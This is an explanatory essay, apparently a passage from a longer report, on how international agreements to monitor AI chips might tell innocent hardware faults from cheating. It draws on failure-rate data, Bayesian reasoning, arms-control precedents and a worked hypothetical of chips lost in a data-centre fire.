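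The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect the city, so Meselson spent years asking Soviet officials for permission to visit. One agreed but backed out after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Another said no evidence remained. Meselson recalls that the meat story did not convince him, but he publicly called it plausible in 1988, after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States.

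Meselson finally got there with a team in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A local politician had a list of 68 people who had died, drawn up so that their families could receive larger pensions. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist married to Meselson, went door to door with two Russian colleagues and asked where each victim had lived and worked, and whether they worked days or nights. The victims' homes were scattered across the southern part of the city, but nearly all of their likely daytime locations fell in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern city limit. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily along that line on only one day. Autopsy specimens also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

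The strip was very strong evidence for a cloud over contaminated meat, because a cloud would produce it and meat sold around a city almost certainly would not. Investigators could have drawn the same map in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in. Instead, the meat story lasted 13 years, while the Soviet Union expanded the programme that had caused the outbreak.

That expansion can't all be attributed to people who believed the story, because the US government had suspected a military accident since 1980 and had no way to force an inspection. The episode does show that people can be cautious about a charge without dropping it. According to Meselson, the CIA had to label such conclusions "possible", "probable" or "confirmed", and his group chose "probable" for an airborne release. In its 1982 estimate on yellow rain, the US intelligence community labelled the use of trichothecenes in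 Laos and Cambodia "confirmed".

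## How an innocent fault in an AI chip could lead to an accusation

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, working together for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make the best ones, so most proposals for international limits on AI rely on monitoring the chips. No such agreement exists yet. If governments signed one, inspectors would have to interpret signals from millions of chips. These chips often break down, and some breakdowns would look like cheating.

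### What inspectors would watch

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include monitoring devices attached to the chips.

To check where chips are, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers messages from servers at known places and each server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

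maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 2 milliseconds means that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

Sealed, tamper-evident enclosures around the chips would show inspectors whether anyone had opened the enclosures. Attestation, a signed report from a chip about its identity or state, would let inspectors check that the chip was running approved firmware (its built-in software). Sensors outside the chips could measure their power use or copy the data passing between them, to test whether a data centre was doing its declared work. Inspectors would also keep a material balance, tracking each chip from the factory until it was scrapped.

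### What exists in December 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that some versions of the security features needed for attestation are already common in AI chips, but many other monitoring technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Scher and Thiergart thought that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, but that most other methods needed years of research.

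The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but does not yet require exported chips to report their location. In May 2025 eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The chip industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says staff from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia already offers customers a tool that can indicate which country their chips are in.

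Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a later version of the bill offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require checks on exported chips. These could be audits, written assurances from trusted companies, or timed messages. The department could also make companies report any check that failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a banned destination. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify the result or repair the equipment. Without that time, they would have to report chips that had simply broken. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, worries instead that the bill is too weak because it asks only for "periodic" audits rather than random ones.

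By early December the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders planned to add to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December. Another of the three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows some sales of the H200 there, which is one generation older. None of the three bills had become law.

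These are one country's export rules, and Huizenga's version would not apply to chips inside the United States. An international agreement would have to cover chips everywhere, and its material balance would start with a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. As with Iraq's bombs, a gap in the figures would not show that anyone was hiding chips.

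### Faults that look like cheating

Every kind of signal has innocent causes that could trigger an alarm:

| What inspectors check | Innocent causes of an alarm | What would look most like cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Dead chip, broken cable, slow network, repair elsewhere | A chip that goes silent, then answers from another country |
| Seals and enclosures | Damage in shipping, a technician replacing a part | A broken seal with no repair record |
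| Attestation | Failed firmware update, new version missing from the approved list, memory fault | Unapproved firmware on many chips at once |
| Power and network sensors | Faulty meter, failed switch, a job that crashed and restarted | More computing than the operator declared |
| Accounting | Mistyped serial number, chips lost or scrapped without a record | Chips that nobody can produce |

A dead chip that is still in its rack is easy to explain, because an inspector can examine it. A broken chip that the operator shredded without noting its serial number is much harder to explain. The operator can't prove that it no longer exists, and a smuggler would also claim that a missing chip had been shredded.

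A slow network can make a location test inconclusive. Suppose a chip in Singapore normally answers a nearby server in 2 milliseconds, but a network fault delays the reply to 30. Judging by the delay alone, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, including Hong Kong. The test can no longer rule out that the chip has moved, but it doesn't show that it has. Treating the result as evidence of a move would be similar to the mistake US analysts made about the Kara Sea tremor when they could not rule out the Russian test site.

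Crashes could also make it look as if a data centre was hiding work. Under some proposals, the operator would have to account for its chips' working hours and show that too few were left over for a secret training run. But when a large job crashes, thousands of chips may sit idle while it restarts and then repeat some of the work. An inspector who compared the finished model with the hours the chips had been available would find many hours unaccounted for. Power readings could show that the chips had been idle for some of those hours, but they wouldn't explain the hours spent repeating work.

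### How often AI hardware fails

A training job that Meta ran on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.84 per server per year, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Hardware caused 78 percent of them. Faulty memory in the chips accounted for 23 percent of all interruptions, network switches and cables for 5 percent, and maintenance and reboots for about 12 percent.

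Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. At that size, restarting the whole job after each failure would leave only 44 percent of the time for training, though Meta's new method raises this to 80 percent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another estimate of one failure every 30 minutes.

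Operators can find the cause of most faults quickly. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. But they also traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and some of those investigations took days. Foreign inspectors with less access would probably take longer.

Ordinary maintenance can also remove the evidence. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, the figure was 73 percent. Restarting makes sense when thousands of chips are idle, but it may erase whatever was in memory when the fault occurred. The chip would then work again, but the operator would have little evidence to show an inspector what caused the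 alarm.

Other faults require equipment to be sent away for repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as having hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. An agreement would therefore have to allow for a steady flow of parts leaving data centres for innocent reasons.

### A thousand false alarms for ten real cases

Suppose an agreement covers one million chips, and somebody tampers with ten of them in one year. The monitoring system detects all ten, but it also gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of the untouched chips each year, or about 1,000.

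chance that an alarm is real = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The test is very good, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But the odds of tampering start at about 1 to 100,000, and by Bayes' rule an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 100. A government that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

Meta's figures suggest that a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would be hard to achieve. If the million chips were in eight-chip servers and failed as often as those in Meta's job, there would be about 105,000 interruptions a year. To stay near 1,000 false alarms, the system could mistake only about 1 percent of these for tampering. Broken cables alone could cause too many false alarms. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a report from Alibaba, another Chinese company, that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month.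 That is about 0.7 percent a year, seven times the false alarm rate in the example.

The result also depends on how many chips the cheats tamper with. If they tampered with 10,000 instead of ten, 91 percent of alarms would be real. A government trying to train a large model in secret would probably need thousands of chips, so inspectors should worry more about a cluster of alarms than about scattered ones. At the false alarm rate in the example, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about ten false alarms a year. If 500 alarms went off in one week, chance would not be a plausible explanation, but a faulty firmware update might be.

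### When two tests fail for the same reason

The obvious response to an alarm is to run a second test. Suppose it also detects all real tampering and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If the two tests are independent, the second will confirm all ten real cases but only about one of the 1,000 false alarms. An alarm that both tests confirm is 91 percent likely to be real.

The next table shows what happens if the tests are not fully independent, because some of the 1,000 false alarms have a cause that always triggers both:

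| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms after both tests | Real cases | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 11 | 10 | 48% |
| 10% | 101 | 10 | 9% |
| 50% | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

Even a 1 percent overlap cuts the chance that a confirmed alarm is real from 91 percent to about half. Such overlaps are likely because a data centre may have thousands of identical machines running the same firmware. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug in storage drives that caused more and more failures on Meta's job. If a location check and an attestation relied on the same faulty firmware, the second would add no evidence to the first.

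A single repair could cause the same problem. Suppose a chip's memory fails. A technician opens the enclosure, which breaks the seal, and installs a replacement part that is not on the approved list, so attestation fails. The chip still does not work, so the technician sends it to a workshop abroad, and it stops answering location checks. The workshop scraps it without recording the serial number. An inspector now has a broken seal, a failed attestation, an unresponsive chip and a gap in the records. All four resulted from one bad memory part, but they look like separate pieces of evidence for tampering. The testimony and samples in the yellow rain case had a similar weakness.

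The inspector would ask to see the chip, and the operator could not produce it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear monitoring. That is sensible when the refusal is real, but an operator who has lost the chip may look just like one who is hiding it.

### China's questions about the H20

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows that the accuser could also be the country being monitored. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and lowered its performance to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden features that could let someone track it or shut it down remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, but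 published no technical evidence of a backdoor at the time.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer then argued in a blog post that kill switches and backdoors would help hackers.

The regulator had some reason to ask, since the Chip Security Act had been introduced in Congress only 11 weeks earlier. But a proposal to put location checks in future chips is weak evidence that existing chips contain a secret off switch. As in the earlier cases, the denial was also weak evidence that they don't.

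A better test would be to scan a chip's circuits and compare them with its published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect match would cover only the scanned chips, and later firmware could change how those chips behaved. Nvidia was therefore in much the same position as Iraq, which had to prove that something did not exist.

The same suspicion could arise under an agreement. A feature that reports a chip's location to foreigners may look like a backdoor to the country being monitored, even if it does nothing else. Huizenga's version of the bill says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but Chinese officials have no obvious way to confirm that a particular chip lacks one.

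### Nvidia's denials about smuggling

Nvidia also long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

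Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its reluctance was a good reason to investigate, but a company might also be reluctant because it wants to protect its customers' secrets. Huang's statement that smuggling happens does not show whether Megaspeed took part.

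Senators disagreed about why the earlier denials had been wrong. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Catherine Cortez Masto said she did not know whether the cause was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Huang said that Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. If so, the company had denied something it could not rule out. Nvidia also had a financial reason not to look hard for smuggling, since evidence of it would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

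A location check might have revealed some of the smuggling earlier, but it would not detect everything that concerns the senators. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and those chips could pass every location check.

The wrong denials about smuggling are a reason to trust Nvidia's denial about the H20 somewhat less, particularly if Warren is right that Huang lied. If he was just ill-informed, the smuggling denials matter much less, because Nvidia designs its chips and is far more likely to know what is inside them than where they go after a sale.

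## Procedures that could clear innocent explanations under a chip agreement

An operator that shreds a broken chip without a witness may struggle to prove it did so, as Iraq did after destroying weapons without inspectors present in 1991. An agreement could prevent many disputes about such chips by specifying in advance what operators must record and keep, and who may examine it.

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft treaty would ban large training runs and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Some of its rules would help an honest operator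 clear itself, but others would make that harder.

### Destroying chips in front of witnesses

The draft requires each government to give a technical body a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip unsupervised. If Iraq had followed such a rule, inspectors would have counted its warheads before Iraq destroyed them.

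Relying on a certificate means trusting the people who signed it, so inspectors should also photograph each chip and store the part that carries its serial number. Other inspectors could then check the work years later. Iraq could eventually account for nearly all its Scud missiles but never its anthrax, mainly because the missiles had serial numbers.

The main drawback is delay. The draft requires 14 days' notice before any chip moves, except in emergencies. Large data centres have failures every day, so operators would need a stock of spare parts or a shorter notice period for repairs. Inspectors could keep their own costs down by destroying dead chips in monthly batches.

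A smuggler could hand over fakes with copied serial numbers and sell the real chips. Inspectors can read the electronic identity of a working chip but not of a dead one, so they would have to open a random sample of the dead chips and compare the circuits with those of a genuine chip.

Witnessed destruction also covers only what a government has declared. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) finished overseeing the destruction of all declared chemical weapons in 2023. Syria's chemical weapons were supposedly gone by 2016, but Syria had not declared everything.

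### Measuring innocent faults beforehand

The US government did not learn until 1987, almost six years after its first accusation, how often people who had not reported a yellow rain attack also tested positive. A chip agreement could prevent such a delay by requiring a one-year trial of its monitoring system before any government may base an accusation on the results. During that year, inspectors would trace the cause of every alarm and calculate a false alarm rate for each chip model and each kind of test.

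Such a trial needs a lot of chips. If inspectors watch *n* untouched chips for a year and get no false alarms, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 chips with no false alarms. The formula holds only if faults are independent. But a firmware bug could affect all 3,000 at once, so the trial should include several data centres with different equipment.

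Inspectors also need to know how efficiently honest operators work. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check whether a data centre's declared work accounts for all the time its chips were running:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × assumed efficiency)

If an honest operator runs its chips for a million hours at 35 percent of their top speed but the inspector assumes 50 percent, the declared work accounts for only 700,000 hours, and 300,000 seem to be missing. UNSCOM had a similar problem when it used the capacity of Iraq's equipment to estimate how much anthrax Iraq could have made. If the inspector assumes 35 percent, an operator that secretly achieves 50 percent can finish the declared work in 700,000 hours and use the other 300,000 for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that good operators achieve in practice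 and helping others reach it.

They also recommend pilot programmes, which could collect these figures, but Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't require a trial period. Alarms would carry less weight during a year-long trial. A government that planned to cheat could also break equipment during the trial so that later tampering looked normal. Comparing failure rates across countries would help expose this, because the same chip model should fail at roughly similar rates in similar conditions.

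### Testing a suspect chip in more than one laboratory

The highest toxin reading in the yellow rain affair came from one laboratory, and two others could not confirm it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has rules meant to catch such errors. Its Verification Annex lets the inspected country keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, and requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample that inspectors send away. The full text published by OPCW also makes samples in the inspectors' hands "inviolable", which protects them from interference in transit.

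OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) mentions a network of these laboratories and regular proficiency tests that decide which ones stay on the list. Inspectors used split samples in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. An OPCW team took its own samples and received portions of those the British authorities had collected. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but their chemical analysis could not establish who had used it.

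Inspectors can give every laboratory a copy of a chip's firmware, but they can't split the chip itself among laboratories as they would a soil sample. Laboratories would have to take turns examining the chip, starting with photographs, X-rays and electrical tests. Only the last laboratory would strip it layer by layer, because that destroys it. If many chips are under suspicion, inspectors can divide them among the laboratories and keep some untouched in case of a later dispute.

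Each laboratory should also receive controls without knowing which they are. For example, it could get the suspect chip along with six untouched chips of the same model and three that a neutral team has tampered with. If a laboratory found tampering in every chip or in none, that would show its results were unreliable, as happened when the UN sent out its yellow rain samples. A laboratory that was guessing would have a 1 in 512 chance of classifying all nine controls correctly.

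Scher and colleagues' draft has no rules for this kind of testing. H100s cost about $31,000 each in 2025, so destroying a few is affordable, but a foreign laboratory that tests them might learn the manufacturer's secrets. The obvious way to cheat is to give the inspectors a clean chip, so inspectors should choose the chips themselves and keep a chain of custody from the rack to the laboratory.

### Prompt reports and records made at the time

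Iraq admitted about eight months late that it had destroyed its hidden weapons, and said it had kept no records. A chip agreement could require operators to report any lost, opened or unresponsive chip within, say, 72 hours. Scher and colleagues require notice of transfers but set no deadline for reporting faults. A chip could be missing for up to 90 days before an update to their register recorded the loss.

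A smuggler could report stolen chips as broken. Random visits would make this risky to do on a large scale. If inspectors visit to check a random 5 percent of reports, a smuggler who files 10 false ones has a 40 percent chance of facing at least one visit, and one who files 100 has a 99 percent chance. Operators could also overwhelm inspectors with trivial reports, so routine faults should go into a monthly summary.

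The rules should also make it worthwhile to correct a false report late, which it rarely was for Iraq. An agreement could waive penalties for operators that correct a false report before inspectors ask about it. If the waiver also covered corrections made after inspectors asked, cheats could lie until they were caught and still avoid penalties.

Suspicion can last a long time when nobody keeps a record, as happened with a cryptographic standard adopted in 2000. The standard used elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many internet connections and relies on mathematical curves that engineers can generate from "seed" numbers. The US National Security Agency supplied the seeds but did not explain where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to produce curves with a weakness only it knew about, giving it a backdoor.

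People searching for the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds relied on an NSA employee's mistaken recollection that they came from a joke phrase. "Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins" (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that one of the company's internal AI models had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result ("The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed", October 2026). This makes a backdoor much less plausible. If the NSA had published the program and its starting time in 2000, anyone could have repeated the calculation then, without relying on an employee's memory.

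Chip operators could keep such records without giving away their secrets. Every day, an operator would calculate a hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and send only the hash to the technical body. If a dispute arose months later, inspectors could check that the logs still matched the hash. A hash can't show that a log was true when the operator wrote it, so inspectors would still need to compare the log with other evidence, such as the electricity supplier's records. Operators would also have to save a faulty chip's memory before restarting it, which takes time and storage.

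### Inspections at short notice

The search of the Yinhe settled a dispute in weeks, while the Soviet Union kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk for 13 years. To avoid such delays, a treaty has to give inspectors a right of entry before a dispute starts, when no one yet knows who will need it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* says governments should first try to settle doubts by exchanging information. A government that receives a request for clarification must answer within 10 days and explain how its answer resolves the matter. If the government that asked is still not satisfied, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council to have experts examine the facts.

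Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member country. The inspected country must let the team establish the relevant facts, but it may protect unrelated secrets and propose other ways to show that it has complied. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree. The final report must describe how well the country cooperated.

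Scher and colleagues based their own procedure on this one but changed some important details:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a request for clarification | Within 10 days | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, answer within 5 days |
| Approval of an inspection | Automatic, unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours | Consensus of a council that starts with only the United States and China |
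| Warning | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Choice of inspectors | Countries may object to names in advance, but not once they have notice of an inspection | The accuser and the accused must both approve them |
| Protection against abuse | The accuser may have to pay | At most 20 inspections a year in each country |

The consensus rule is a serious flaw because it would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of yellow rain. The Convention avoids this by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the vote. With only two members, the chip council could not copy this rule, because a dispute between them would leave nobody to vote. It would need more members, or inspections would have to go ahead automatically.

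OPCW reports that no member of the Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection or used the related procedure for investigating alleged chemical attacks. Governments have instead arranged special missions, including in Syria, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use. OPCW (2025) also points out that its staff can't start an investigation unless a government asks for one.

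Publicity may be one reason for this reluctance. Open Nuclear Network (2024), which works to reduce nuclear risks, studied cases under the chemical and biological weapons treaties and found that formal requests for clarification create "a very public stage". It thinks governments can build confidence more easily behind the scenes. A chip agreement will produce far more false alarms than a chemical weapons treaty, so its members need a private, routine way to ask each other questions. Visits should be routine too, so that asking for one doesn't amount to an accusation.

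Companies will worry about protecting their models and code. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read their monitoring devices on site while the owner watches, as nuclear inspectors do. They also suggest letting the owner open a random sample of the devices to check for spying equipment. A test of the data centre's work could at first give only a yes or no answer, then more detail if doubts remained. A few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm, but not a large AI model.

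A cheat could use the 24 hours before access to remove chips or wipe logs. Under the draft, inspectors may watch the site during that time and search vehicles that leave, which would make it hard to remove a rack. These measures wouldn't stop anyone from deleting data, but the daily hashes would show that logs were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten found challenge inspections in six of the eight proposals they compared, but they did not examine how the proposals would settle disputes.

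### Saying in advance what would settle a question

Thirteen days before the invasion, UNMOVIC gave Security Council members its detailed list of what Iraq could do about each unresolved issue. A chip agreement could include such lists from the start, one for each common kind of alarm. If a seal were broken, for example, an operator might have to supply a repair record and the replaced part, and make the technician available for an interview.

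Each list should also include something that an honest operator could provide after losing its paperwork. Otherwise the operator, like Iraq, would be unable to prove that its explanation was true. For example, an operator without a repair record might let inspectors compare the chip's firmware and circuits with those of untouched chips.

Governments would have to negotiate these lists and update them whenever the hardware changed. Scher and colleagues' draft has nothing similar, although its technical body could recommend ways to resolve a dispute. Cheats could also use a published list to learn what to forge. At least one item should therefore come from someone the accused does not control, such as a foreign supplier, and inspectors should not reveal in advance which chips or records they will check.

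### Separating the investigators from the accuser

In the yellow rain affair, one government made the accusation, ran most of the tests and withheld its field team's doubts. A chip agreement could require a separate technical body to publish its findings, whether they helped the accuser or the accused.

The draft includes such a body, but its independence is limited. The United States and China would appoint its director, whom they could recall, and each could veto its decisions. But the body must give both governments everything it receives or produces. If one government used the body's data to accuse the other, it could not hide results that contradicted the accusation, because the accused government would already have them.

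This openness would also help a cheat work out what inspectors have missed, because it would show exactly what they have seen. The body could reduce that risk by sharing its plans for random checks only after carrying out the checks. It would need its own laboratories and engineers so that it didn't depend on the companies and governments it was supposed to check.

Both governments would still gather their own intelligence, and either could accuse the other without waiting for the technical body. An agreement could ask them to submit accusations privately first, but neither is likely to promise to stay silent in an emergency.

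### Matching the response to the evidence

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then look more closely at the suspicious site and, if needed, use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. Pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that the researchers use elsewhere. That may be worthwhile if a dangerous training run could be under way, but not if the only evidence is one broken seal.

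The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. Its council could order extra monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions. A government could also sabotage or bomb data centres if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or about to start. The draft calls this a last resort, requires the action to be proportionate and has the council review it. But the review may come after the attack, and the draft does not specify how strong credible evidence must be. Powell's speech on Iraq seemed credible to many people, so an attack should require something close to the criminal standard of proof. The technical body should also have confirmed the key facts, unless there is no time.

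A patient cheat could keep every incident too small to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, so that a series of ambiguous violations is still punished to some degree. These penalties could also fall on operators with bad luck or old equipment. Figures from the trial period would help establish how many broken seals are normal. A data centre with ten times that number deserves a closer look, even if each broken seal has a plausible explanation.

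### A rack of chips lost in a fire

A hypothetical case shows how these rules might work together. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, 64 chips in one rack, each as powerful as an H100, stop responding to location checks. By noon, the operator has reported that a fire destroyed them and has sent their serial numbers. A rival government suspects that someone stole the chips and set the fire to hide the theft.

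The rival asks privately for clarification, and the accused government has five days to answer. The technical body has time to investigate properly because a small number of chips would take months to complete a training run of the size that Scher and colleagues' draft bans. They estimate that 16 H100s would need two years, so 64 would need about six months.

The technical body tells the operator to make the site safe but leave the remains where they are. There is a precedent in Syria, where OPCW (2026) advised the new authorities to protect undeclared items at their original location until its experts could visit, which took months because the area was unsafe. In the fire case, inspectors arrive on Wednesday. The list for fires tells them and the operator what to look for:

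| Evidence | If the chips burned | If somebody removed them first |
|---|---|---|
| Fire service report | Confirms a fire | Also confirms a fire |
| Power records | Normal use until the fire | A drop beforehand, unless something else was drawing power |
| Seals and cameras | No interference before the fire | A broken seal or a gap in the recording |
| Remains | About as many chips as in a test fire, of the right model | Too few chips, or the wrong model |
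| Location checks afterwards | Silence | Silence, or a reply from elsewhere |

The fire service report does little to distinguish an accident from smuggling (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a smuggler would have set a real fire. The remains of the chips are the most important evidence. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, which is hotter than most building fires, so the chips should still be recognisable even if they have fallen off their boards.

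The technical body burns a similar rack of dead chips from its own store to find out what an innocent fire leaves behind. It can recognise 95 percent of them afterwards, which would be about 61 out of 64. Inspectors find the remains of 61 chips in the operator's rack. They can read 40 serial numbers, and all match the register. The power records show normal use until 2 a.m. and match the hashes the operator sent before the fire.

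Two laboratories then examine 12 of the 61 chips, chosen at random and mixed with burned chips of other models as controls. Both laboratories identify all 12 as the right model. If a smuggler had replaced 16 of the 61 with older chips, a sample of 12 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one replacement. If the smuggler had replaced only three, the chance would be 49 percent.

After a month the technical body reports that the fire very probably destroyed at least most of the chips and that three are unaccounted for, but it does not report a violation. Three H100s would need more than ten years to complete a banned training run, so the missing chips are not an emergency. They stay on the register as missing, and inspectors make a few extra visits to the operator. If the same operator later lost three chips in each of several more fires, inspectors would have reason to reopen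 the case.

Now suppose the operator's account is false. The laboratories find that seven of the 12 chips are an older model, and a camera recording has a two-hour gap on the Saturday before the fire. The technical body gives both governments this evidence and asks the accused government for a new explanation within five days. The operator may have deceived its own government, so what matters at this stage is whether that government helps find the chips. Inspectors recount every chip at the operator's other sites, interview the weekend staff separately and ask other countries to watch for the missing serial numbers.

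If inspectors find the chips at a smuggler's warehouse and the government prosecutes the people responsible, extra monitoring of the operator may be enough. If they find them in a secret government data centre, sanctions are justified. If they never find them, the council could require more monitoring and refuse to approve replacements. The false account would be strong evidence that somebody took the chips, but on its own it would not show that the government was training a banned model.

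The hardest fraud to detect would use real chips of the right model that had already failed. A smuggler could put these in the rack, copy the missing chips' serial numbers onto them and set the fire. The laboratories would find the right circuits and matching serial numbers. The best defence is the rule about witnessed destruction, because an operator that has to account for every dead chip would have few to burn. Inspectors should also store dead chips under seal until they destroy them, and count them again after any fire.
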